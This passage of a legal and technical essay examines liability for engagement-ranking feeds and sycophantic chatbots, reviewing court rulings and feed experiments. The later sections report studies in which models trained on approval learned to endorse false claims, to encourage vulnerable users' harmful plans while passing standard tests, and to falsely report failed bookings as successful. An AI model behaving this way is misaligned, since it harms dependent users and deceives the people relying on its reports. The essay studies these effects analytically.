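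Eighteen days later the Ninth Circuit decided *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), a case about the persecution of the Rohingya, a largely Muslim minority in Myanmar. The claimants sought at least $150 billion from Meta on behalf of a class, and they centred their case on the objective. They alleged that Facebook's 2009 algorithm boosted whatever drew engagement, in order to keep people online and sell advertising. They also alleged that hateful posts drew more engagement, and that the likes and comments encouraged their writers to produce more. Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote the court's opinion, imagined a user who posts a recipe for fish curry and then a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy. The story provokes a fight in the comments, Facebook shows it to more people, and the user stops posting recipes.

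Section 230 barred all the claims. Facebook had recommended content "to maximize engagement", Nelson wrote, and under the Ninth Circuit's precedents that is publishing.

All three judges applied those precedents but criticised them. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, would have let the claims proceed. She considered a recommendation a message from the platform itself, and compared the platform to a matchmaker or a direct marketer. Judge Nelson agreed that the court had read the word "publisher" too broadly, but he doubted that Facebook was a product and expected the claims to fail anyway. He also thought the 2009 algorithm was too primitive for a test case because, as he understood it, Facebook had not tailored it to individual users. Berzon disagreed about the tailoring, because the complaint also described recommendations based on users' interests.

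The result for a claimant depends heavily on the court and on what the objective allegedly did. The table applies each court's reasoning to two invented complaints:

| Would Section 230 bar this claim? | Federal courts in California | Third Circuit | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objective kept a child scrolling all night, whatever the posts were | Yes, on the MDL judge's reasoning | Probably not | Probably not |
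| The objective steered a depressed child towards videos about suicide | Yes | Probably not | Probably yes |

A Massachusetts lawyer therefore has a reason to plead compulsive use and say little about the worst videos, even if a jury would remember those most. The Rohingya claim would probably have failed in Massachusetts too, because it depended on the content of the posts.

### Appeals and delays

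The Rohingya claimants asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear their case. Meta opposed the request in June 2026, as Curley (2026) reported in *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. In the meantime, the old precedents still bind judges, as the November decision about Instagram shows. The claimant in that case also blamed Instagram's algorithms for connecting traffickers with vulnerable users. The Ninth Circuit panel held that Section 230 barred this theory and that *Moody* had not overruled *Dyroff*.

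Claimants won a procedural ruling in August, when the Ninth Circuit dismissed pretrial appeals by Meta and TikTok in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). The companies had challenged rulings by Judge Gonzalez Rogers that let many of the MDL claims continue. The court held that Section 230 gives a company a defence against liability, not a right to avoid being sued. A company that loses a Section 230 argument early in a case must therefore normally wait until final judgment to appeal. By then, the claimants may have obtained internal documents and told a jury about them.

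Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objected on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that services "big and small" would find it harder to end such cases early. The worry is reasonable for a small forum that cannot afford a trial, but less so for Meta. The ruling also went partly against the claimants, because the court also dismissed their own appeals against the parts of the lower-court rulings that favoured the companies.

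Only the Supreme Court can settle the disagreement among the appeals courts, and it has so far avoided doing so. In 2023 it decided *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations, without interpreting Section 230. In late June 2026 Meta sent the justices the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's opinion with an application for more time, which usually precedes a request for review.

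### The trouble with a neutral objective

Section 230 does not protect a company that helps to develop unlawful content. In *Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit distinguished such help from providing "neutral tools". The site matched people looking for housemates and allegedly required users to answer questions about topics such as their family status. The court treated the site as partly responsible for any discrimination in those answers, but not for what users chose to write in a blank comments box.

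An engagement objective looks more like the comments box. It adds up predicted clicks and comments whatever the post is about. The court regarded Facebook's algorithm as neutral because the Rohingya claimants had not plausibly alleged that it treated posts against the Rohingya differently from any others. In Massachusetts, however, indifference to content helped the state's claim get past Section 230, since the state could argue that Instagram's design harmed children whatever they saw.

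A claimant in California could try to show that an objective was not neutral. The extra weight Facebook once gave "angry" reactions is probably weak evidence of this, because the formula counted reactions regardless of topic. Showing that a company knew about a bad effect and profited from it may not be enough either. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), users alleged that Meta had sought business from advertisers it knew were breaking its rules. The Ninth Circuit held that this did not materially contribute to what made the advertisements unlawful.

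A claim might survive if the harmful criterion is written into the objective. In *Vargas v. Facebook* (2023), an unpublished decision, the Ninth Circuit refused to protect Facebook over tools it had created for selecting who saw housing advertisements by criteria such as race. An objective with a positive weight on "contains ethnic hatred" would presumably lose its protection too, but companies are very unlikely to write one. An ordinary engagement objective can promote hateful posts without such a term, as long as people keep replying to them.

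A claimant who alleges that an objective favours harmful posts also makes the content of those posts part of the claim. That would hurt the claimant in Massachusetts, where it is safest to allege that the content made no difference.

### Is ranking separable from publishing?

Eric Goldman, a law professor who has long defended Section 230, thinks the Massachusetts court drew a false distinction. In *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026), he compares a feed to a printed newspaper, where running a story, putting it on the front page and sizing its headline are all part of one publishing decision. He argues that if courts separate the choice of material from its presentation, every claimant will say they are suing only over the design that promoted a post, and nothing will remain of Section 230. In *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section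 230*, he makes a related argument about the Rohingya case, that a law that did not protect recommendations would protect little more than file storage.

He is largely right about the mechanics of a ranking objective. Few people reach the end of a feed, so moving a post from first place to five-hundredth is much the same as not showing it. Berzon's comparison with a matchmaker does not fully rebut this point, because publishers also try to find readers for particular books.

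The Massachusetts court had a better reply. It accepted that infinite scroll and autoplay are ways of publishing, but asked where the harm came from. Meta objected that nobody could become addicted to the features without some content to look at, and Goldman likewise wonders what else users could be addicted to. The court answered that a feature's need for content does not make the content the source of the harm. Similarly, a complaint that a casino has no clocks is not about its games, even though the casino needs games to operate. EPIC, a privacy group that had supported the state in court, welcomed the decision in *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Recognizes Section 230 Is No Bar* (2026) as a step towards holding companies accountable.

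The reply works better for autoplay than for an objective. Autoplay starts the next video whatever it is, while a system trained to maximize engagement picks from millions of videos the one this child is least likely to turn off. If it had picked at random, the child might well have gone to bed. The objective may not favor any subject, but its effect on one person depends on which videos the system picks. A company could therefore argue that the content element is present, and the Massachusetts decision does not clearly rule that out.

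### The First Amendment after *Moody*

The First Amendment gives companies a separate defence, which can defeat a tort claim that would punish protected speech. It can cover a company's own speech, whereas Section 230 protects a company only for what others provide. A company that calls its feed its own expression therefore strengthens its First Amendment defence but, under *Anderson*, gives up its Section 230 defence. Claimants face a risk too, as Goldman suggests that the Massachusetts court may have revived Meta's First Amendment defence by accepting that the disputed features were part of publishing.

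*Moody* does not settle whether an engagement objective counts as expression. The Supreme Court was considering platforms that enforced their own standards about acceptable posts. As Nelson notes, Justice Amy Coney Barrett pointed out in a separate opinion that the majority had not resolved the status of algorithms that purely maximise engagement. A company takes a position when it removes racist posts, but showing people whatever they are likely to watch longest does not obviously express one, since the same program would promote chess as readily as conspiracy theories. But someone chose to maximise viewing time, and Berzon regards every recommendation as a message from the company, even one produced by an engagement-maximising algorithm.

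Few real objectives reward engagement alone, however. X's formula subtracts heavily from a post's score if users are likely to report it, and companies commonly combine engagement predictions with rules about what they will promote. A court might have to decide whether the disputed weight, or the feed as a whole, expresses anything.

The claimant's proposed alternative may be more expressive than the alleged defect. A weight on "worth my time" reflects an opinion that feeds should favour what people value on reflection, whereas a weight on clicks is based on what people do. Requiring a company to adopt that opinion comes closer to what the Supreme Court objected to in *Moody*, where the states wanted platforms to carry messages the platforms would rather leave out. The claimant could reduce this risk by proposing only a lower weight on comments, if that would have been safer.

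In the Northern District of California order, Gonzalez Rogers did not decide whether the First Amendment bars a claim against a ranking objective, because she applied it only to the defects that Section 230 had not already excluded. She found that the First Amendment did not protect photo filters, because they were neutral tools with no expressive purpose. But she found that it did protect the timing of notifications that the companies wrote themselves, such as Snapchat's awards for frequent use, even if they had chosen the timing to increase addictive use. The claim would have required the companies to change when and how much they spoke. If a court regarded a feed as the company's own speech, the same reasoning could defeat a claim against the feed's ranking objective.

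### Why chatbot makers have less protection

A chatbot maker has a weaker claim to Section 230 immunity because its own system writes the replies. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information. When ChatGPT tells a user that a terrible plan is brilliant, the sentence comes from OpenAI's model, not from another user, and it shouldn't matter that no employee wrote it. Gonzalez Rogers treated Snapchat's awards as Snap's own content even though Snap allegedly based them on data it had collected about users.

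Companies can reply that the user supplied the prompt and that other people wrote most of the text on which the model trained. They can also point out that the 1996 statute covers providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which seems to fit a language model. But the MDL judge rejected a similar argument from the social media companies, explaining that those words help identify who can claim protection, and that the protection still extends only to information from others. A company might be protected when its chatbot reproduces a web page word for word, but probably not when the chatbot encourages a teenager's suicide plan in new sentences.

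A training objective is therefore easier to challenge in a chatbot than in a feed. Because the chatbot's replies are the company's own, the claimant can admit that a different reward would have changed every reply without undermining the claim. But it is still harder to prove what effect the reward had than to prove what effect a feed's weights had.

The First Amendment could still protect a chatbot's replies. In *Garcia*, the judge was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that Character.AI's output was speech. If a later court rules that such output is speech, a company might defend a reward for agreeable answers as a choice about its tone. The claimant would answer that nobody at the company chose the chatbot's words.

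## What experiments that change a feed's ranking objective have found

A claimant who overcomes defences under Section 230 and the First Amendment must still prove that the objective caused the feed's behaviour and that this behaviour hurt someone. The ideal experiment would randomly assign people to feeds that draw on the same posts and differ only in their ranking weights. A platform can run this experiment at any time, but outside researchers rarely can because they lack the platform's predictions and its full stock of posts. Instead, they have approximated it, often with browser extensions that copy or rearrange a person's feed.

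### The same tweets in a different order

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied 806 adult Twitter users in the United States. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking and, at the same moment, the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated these tweets, about twenty each, in random order. Each person rated both sets instead of being assigned to one feed, so differences between people cannot explain the results.

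The team reported effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely the ratings varied. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Tweets chosen by the engagement ranking expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24) than the latest tweets did. They also left readers feeling slightly worse about those opponents (0.17). Among political tweets alone, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75. The engagement feed was more intense, not just more negative, since readers also felt a little happier after its tweets (0.12).

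When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, participants rated the tweets selected by the algorithm only slightly higher than the latest tweets overall (by 0.06), and they rated the political tweets it selected lower (by 0.18). Twitter had found in its own tests that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site.

The researchers also tested a third ranking. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and minus 1 if not, and kept the ten highest. This is close to putting all the weight on "worth my time" in the two-post example. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. However, it contained fewer attacks on the participant's own side but about as many on the other side. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely avoided this imbalance.

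This experiment is good evidence that an objective changes what a person sees, even when the pool of tweets is tiny. It is much weaker evidence of harm, because participants reported their reactions to single tweets right after reading them. The stated-preference feed also did not differ significantly from the engagement feed in how readers felt about the two political sides. The comparison between the two feeds was exploratory, and the engagement algorithm had already picked about half of the tweets in the pool.

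### More use without more satisfaction

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to explain why people would spend longer on a feed they hardly prefer. In the model, users' choices in the moment conflict with what they want on reflection. The platform aims to make its users happy, but it can only observe what they do.

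In a simplified version with invented numbers, the first video someone watches at night is worth 3 points more to them than going to bed, and each further video subtracts 0.2 points because of lost sleep. After every video, they watch another on impulse with probability *p*. Otherwise they stop and think, and go to bed. On average they watch *p*/(1 − *p*) further videos, so the visit is worth 3 − 0.2*p*/(1 − *p*) points.

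| Chance that impulse takes over | Average videos per visit | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 0.95 | 20 | −0.8 |

A company that raises *p* from 0.50 to 0.90 makes visits five times longer, but the user gets less than half as much from each one. At 0.95 a visit is not worth starting, and a user who realises this deletes the app. Kleinberg and his co-authors derive the same pattern in their fuller model, where changes to a platform steadily raise engagement until users suddenly quit.

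Other changes raise use and satisfaction together. If the company made every further video worth 0.2 points more than sleep, the user would watch longer and be better off. The company's record of minutes watched could be the same in both cases. An increase in watch-time is therefore not enough to prove either a claimant's case that the objective was defective or a company's case that users benefited.

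The Twitter results fit this model but don't confirm it, because people can have other reasons for staying on a feed they only slightly prefer. The model is also about wasted time, which is not an injury. In the model, users quit once they see that the app is bad for them, whereas the lawsuits about addiction allege that children could not quit.

### Why chronological order is a poor comparison

The largest early experiments compared whole algorithms with chronological order. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to move a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to feeds that showed the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms, but over about three months the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or in affective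 polarisation (how much more people like their own party's supporters than the other party's). A companion experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced what 23,377 adult Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources and also found no effect on polarisation.

A company can fairly cite these results against anyone who says that engagement ranking obviously divides people. They are less informative about the objective itself, because switching to chronological order changes several things at once. It removes the engagement weights, the recommendations from accounts the user doesn't follow, and any filters that push down spam or unreliable posts. It also rewards accounts for posting often. In the two-post example, the later of A and B would come first, whatever the weights on clicks, comments and "worth my time".

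Guess and colleagues report that in the 2020 experiment, people on the chronological feed saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. If the extra political and untrustworthy content made some people more hostile and the drop in uncivil content made them less so, the average could stay at zero although each change had an effect. *Soule* calls for a comparison with the same car without the defect, and a chronological feed is more like a different car because it changes several things at once.

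Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out another weakness in the comparison. After the election, Meta made temporary emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud, so for part of the experiment the researchers were comparing chronological order with an unusually cautious version of the feed. Bagchi and colleagues warned that readers might wrongly conclude that the everyday algorithm reduces political misinformation. Their criticism mainly concerns what people saw, and it doesn't show that the everyday algorithm would have polarised anyone. But it illustrates why a claimant must establish which weights applied on which dates.

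A later experiment on X suggests that switching an algorithm off may not reveal its effects. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, turning the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Among people already on the algorithmic feed, turning it off had no significant effect on either. Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarisation.

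The researchers found that people newly exposed to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, while people who turned it off kept following the same accounts, which probably explains the difference. An algorithm's influence can therefore continue after people stop using it, which may be why Meta's users seemed unaffected when theirs was removed. If someone joined a platform at eleven, a court would have to consider what would have happened under a different objective from the first day, and an experiment that changed their feed at seventeen would not show that. But only 24 per cent of the participants had been using the chronological feed, and they had deliberately chosen it, so they may have differed from the others. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other measured differences, but could not rule out unmeasured ones.

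The X experiment also does not identify which part of the algorithm was responsible. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes, on average, as those in the chronological feed, which is what an engagement objective would produce. They were also more conservative and came from news organisations less than half as often. Gauthier and colleagues note that such effects depend partly on the preferences of a platform's owner. The conservative lean might come from the weights on engagement or from something else in the system, and the experiment cannot separate these causes because it only switched the whole algorithm on or off.

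### Turning hostile posts up and down

Other researchers have left X's algorithm running and changed its output. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. Participants saw their ordinary feeds for three days, and then a browser extension rearranged some of those feeds for a week. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for political violence, and a post with at least four counted as hostile. The extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and inserted extra ones at random positions for another. Each group had its own control group.

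An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives fuller figures. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be very small. People who saw more hostile posts felt 2.5 degrees colder. These shifts sound larger when the researchers compare them to about three years of change in US polarisation.

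Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they had not removed anything from people's feeds. Yet participants in the reduced group saw 91 per cent fewer hostile posts, which gives some support to Goldman's argument that burying a post is much the same as not showing it. In the other group, the extra posts came from other participants' feeds, so the experiment changed which posts were available as well as their order.

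This experiment gives a claimant evidence, missing from the Twitter study, that a change in ranking alters how people feel days later. But it does not show that an engagement objective puts hostile posts in front of people. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi's team found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. A lawyer who combined the two studies into one causal argument would be relying on a link that neither study tested.

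### Swapping one objective for another

An experiment on Bluesky tests more of this chain at once. Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds for its users, so researchers can write the objective themselves. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how William Brady and his colleagues assigned 2,000 US users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election:

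- a feed that ranked posts by predicted engagement, as X and Meta do;
- a chronological feed;
- a "diversified" feed that pushed down toxic posts and very frequent posters, and favoured posts likely to start a constructive conversation.

The engagement feed showed people about 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than chronological order did before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. The diversified feed showed people less outrage than the engagement feed did, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. However, the engagement feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. The peer review file for Brady's *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) shows that *Nature* reviewed the plan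 before the study began, so the researchers could not quietly drop a disappointing outcome.

The comparison between the engagement and diversified feeds comes closest to testing one objective against another, although the diversified feed changed several weights at once. The researchers designed their engagement feed to resemble those of larger platforms, so the comparison is evidence about that kind of objective, but a company could reply that its own formula has safeguards the researchers' version left out.

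The longest of these experiments ran for six months and changed feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X together. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 adults to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. Three of the alternatives inserted new posts, so they changed the material as well as the order. The other two only reordered what the platform had supplied. One ranked posts by qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and the other also subtracted points for traits such as insults and moral outrage.

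Across all five alternatives, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, or 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties. The reordering that penalised insults and outrage reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations. The reordering without penalties had no significant effect, but the two results were too close together to show that the penalties made the difference. The researchers found no significant change in empathy for the other party, support for political violence or knowledge of the news. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (0.038 standard deviations), mainly because of two of the alternatives that inserted posts.

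People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. A company could not assume from these results that any change to its ranking would drive users away.

These effects are tiny, but there are reasons to think a platform-wide change would do more. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and it rearranged only the first few dozen posts that each platform had already selected using its own objective. Writers and politicians had no reason to change what they posted, since almost all their readers still had the old feed. A trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry addresses this last problem by giving whole groups of users separate versions of a news feed, so that each group's clicks shape its own rankings. It was due to run from March to October 2026. Its planned outcomes are engagement and the concentration of attention on a few publishers, not harm.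 Until somebody measures how a platform-wide change affects harm, a defendant can point to the measured effect of 0.027.

### Adults for weeks, children for years

The lawsuits mostly allege depression, addiction and similar injuries in people who began using social media as children and continued for years. The following outcomes are the closest the experiments came to measuring those injuries.

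| Experiment | Time before the last measurement | Closest measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | One sitting | Sadness and anxiety after a tweet | Higher with engagement ranking, by 0.09 and 0.12 standard deviations |
| Piccardi and colleagues | One week | Anger and sadness | About 4 to 5 points out of 100 lower while scrolling past fewer hostile posts; no significant difference afterwards |
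| Gauthier and colleagues | Seven weeks | Wellbeing | No significant effect from switching the algorithm on or off |
| Stray and colleagues | Three to four months | A standard five-question wellbeing index | No significant effect |

None of these studies was designed to examine children, and the average participant in the X experiment was about fifty. Teenagers may well react differently, but another experiment would have to test that before anyone could cite it in court as a result. The posts were mostly about politics, whereas the claims often concern body image, self-harm or lost sleep.

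The two null results on wellbeing deserve weight because they come from the larger and longer experiments. They make it less likely that engagement ranking noticeably harms the average adult within a few months, but they cannot exclude serious harm to a few people. If an objective lowered the wellbeing of one user in 200 by two standard deviations, a very large effect, and did not affect anyone else, the average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations. That is less than half the polarisation effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge and would probably go undetected, yet on a platform with 100 million users, half a million people would be harmed. A claimant can use this arithmetic to explain why a null result does not defeat the claim, but it does not prove that this many people were harmed.

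Most of the positive findings also have a legal drawback, because they depend on which posts people saw. The findings on use would help a Massachusetts claimant more, since that claimant has reason to keep content out of the case. Meta's users spent much less time on the platforms after losing the algorithm, and X's users became more engaged after gaining it. But using an app more is not the same as being addicted to it, and the researchers did not measure addiction.

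A platform could run the missing experiment without exposing any child to extra risk by giving a random group of teenagers a feed with less weight on engagement, leaving the others with the usual one, and following the health of both groups for a year or two. Stanford University (2025) reports that the outside researchers who ran the X re-ranking experiment are looking into changes that might improve mental health, but their method works in a desktop browser, and people do most of their scrolling on phones.

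## How training on user approval produces sycophantic chatbots

Researchers can test a feed's objective by rearranging posts, but a chatbot's objective shapes the model during training, before anyone uses it. A claimant who argues that training on user approval caused harm must explain how a mild preference among the people who rate replies could become a strong tendency in the model.

The usual explanation is that raters choose agreeable replies somewhat too often, a reward model learns to score such replies higher, and reinforcement learning then makes them far more common.

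### How a mild preference becomes a strong tendency

Developers commonly build reward models on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a rater picks the higher-scoring of two replies with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*d*)), where *d* is the difference between the replies' rewards. If raters choose the agreeing reply about 62 per cent of the time, its reward is therefore 0.5 higher than the other reply's.

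Training then adjusts the model to maximize its average reward, minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. The penalty is beta multiplied by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Beta sets the strength of the penalty, so a low beta lets the model move further to increase its reward.

At the best compromise, shifting probability from one reply to another gains nothing. This requires the reward minus beta × log(new probability / starting probability) to be the same for every reply to a given prompt. Rearranging gives the standard result:

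new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / beta) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model endorses a user's false claim 30 per cent of the time (odds of 0.43), agreeing replies receive 0.5 more reward than correcting ones, and beta is 0.25. Training multiplies the odds by exp(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4, so the model then endorses the claim about 76 per cent of the time. With beta at 0.5, the multiplier is 2.7 and the result is about 54 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other preferences.

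| How often raters choose the agreeing reply | Reward advantage for agreeing | Endorsement after training, beta 0.5 | Endorsement after training, beta 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.41 | 16% | 8% |
| 50% | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 39% | 49% |
| 62% | 0.50 | 54% | 76% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 70% | 93% |

A preference of 55 to 45 would be easy to miss among many ratings, yet it can raise the model's rate of endorsing the claim from 30 to 49 per cent. Conversely, raters who slightly prefer correction produce a less sycophantic model. The starting rate also matters, since a model that endorsed the claim only 1 per cent of the time would reach about 7 per cent under the conditions that took the other from 30 to 76. In the 76 per cent case, about 30 of every 76 endorsements would have occurred without any reward for agreeing.

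Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this kind of training increases sycophancy. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and their beta is the reciprocal of the one used here.) They showed that when training optimises strongly for reward, comparing average rewards can give the wrong prediction. Suppose every correcting reply scores 0.1, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, scores 0.8. Agreeing replies average only 0.08, but with beta at 0.25, training still raises endorsement from 30 to about 49 per cent because the exponential gives the few highest-scoring replies so much weight.

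The formula describes an ideal end point that real training only approximates. A court can learn from it that a small bias in the ratings could be enough to produce sycophancy, but not whether a particular company's ratings contained such a bias.

### Do people prefer to be agreed with?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported early evidence of such a bias. They studied 15,000 pairs of replies that crowdworkers had compared for the AI company Anthropic. They used GPT-4 to label how each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then fitted a statistical model to predict which reply the crowdworkers had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and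 the crowdworkers also favoured truthful replies. That puts the bias near the 55 per cent row of the table.

More recent work suggests that the preference varies between datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, graded how agreeable the replies were in three sets of human comparisons. In Anthropic's data, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points, and the rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries.

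Much of this was a preference for agreeing with users who were right, which is not a fault, so the cases where the user was wrong are more informative. For invalid claims about morals and relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and minus 2.3 in Community Alignment. The bias in human feedback varies with whom a company asks and how, and a claimant can criticise those choices. Meta builds chatbots and has an interest in playing down the role of ratings, although the same paper criticises other things developers do.

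People may also dislike too much flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) let 1,500 participants consult a chatbot about tasks such as investing and sharing money. The ordinary version was already 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported a participant's inclination than one that opposed it. Participants found a version instructed to be more sycophantic less useful and less enjoyable. These were mostly calm decisions about money and policy, so someone who turns to a chatbot in distress may react differently.

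Shapira and colleagues conjecture that agreement will earn more reward when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because a user who holds a false belief will tend to mark down a correction. They did not test this. If they are right, training a chatbot on users' thumbs-up ratings carries a greater risk of sycophancy than training it on ratings from paid, independent annotators.

### What reward models learn from the ratings

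Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models absorb such a bias, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts.

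So the reward favoured correction on most prompts. The researchers tested whether the reward's preference affected sycophancy by drawing several replies from a model and keeping the one with the highest reward. As the number of draws grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This tests the mechanism directly, because the replies were selected by reward alone.

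Reward models differ greatly in how much a user's suggestion affects their ratings. *One Bias After Another* (2026) took questions on which public reward models had favoured the right answer and measured how often they switched after the user suggested a wrong one. The rate ranged from about 12 per cent for one model on one set of questions to 87 per cent for another on multiple-choice mathematics. A claimant can therefore infer little about OpenAI's reward model from tests of other reward models.

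Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model for Anthropic's commercial chatbot Claude 2 on 266 popular misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the correction usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the researchers had picked each sycophantic reply as the highest scorer of 4,096 attempts. The results show how much sycophancy strong optimisation could find, which is more than ordinary users of Claude 2 would have met.

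### What happens when a model trains on the reward

The results for actual training are mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, including biased feedback on users' work and repetition of their mistakes. But when they used the reward model from that training to choose the best of up to 32 replies from another model, the chosen replies repeated users' mistakes less often. Claude 2 was also already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

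Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison. They trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the same prompts and varied only the instructions given to the language model that graded the replies. The instructions came in pairs, one rewarding a value such as supportiveness or social harmony and the other rewarding its opposite. The researchers asked the model Claude Opus to write them and did not mention sycophancy, but for social harmony it instructed the grader to favour replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

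After 1,000 training steps, models rewarded for the value agreed inappropriately on 39.9 per cent of test questions, against 36.9 per cent for their partners. The gap grew throughout training, from 0.3 points at step 10, and was in the same direction for all 20 values. This is good evidence that changing the reward alone can make a model more sycophantic. But the effect is only about 3 points, and the researchers had searched for values likely to produce it. Among 20 random values, some made the model more sycophantic and some less. The grader was a machine, so the experiment did not test approval by users.

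### Training on thumbs-up from vulnerable users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did test training on user approval, though with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model, and had other language models play users and give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They then trained the model on these ratings over several rounds.

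In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, and gave a thumbs-up if it encouraged them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training. In another setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded.

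The researchers then made only some of the therapy users easy to exploit, since in reality not everyone rewards bad advice. Even when these users made up 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to recognise them from background information in the conversation. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else sensible advice. This happened even when the model was not told that these users were gullible.

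The formula helps explain why such a small minority matters, because it applies to each prompt separately, and a prompt includes whatever the model knows about the user. If replies that encourage a dependent user get more reward from that user, training makes those replies more likely in that user's conversations, even if the other 98 per cent of users prefer different ones.

When only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A company could therefore pass those tests honestly and still have a product that harms the people most likely to sue. The experiment cannot show that this has happened, because the researchers decided in advance what the simulated users would reward, but it does show that a model can learn to target exploitable users without any engineer intending it.

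Real users took part in an earlier commercial experiment. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, worked on Chai, an app for chatting with invented characters. They trained reward models on signs of engagement, such as whether the user kept talking. For each message the chatbot drafted four replies, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted engagement. In trials on new users, 30 days after the start, the choice of signal made a clear difference:

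| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

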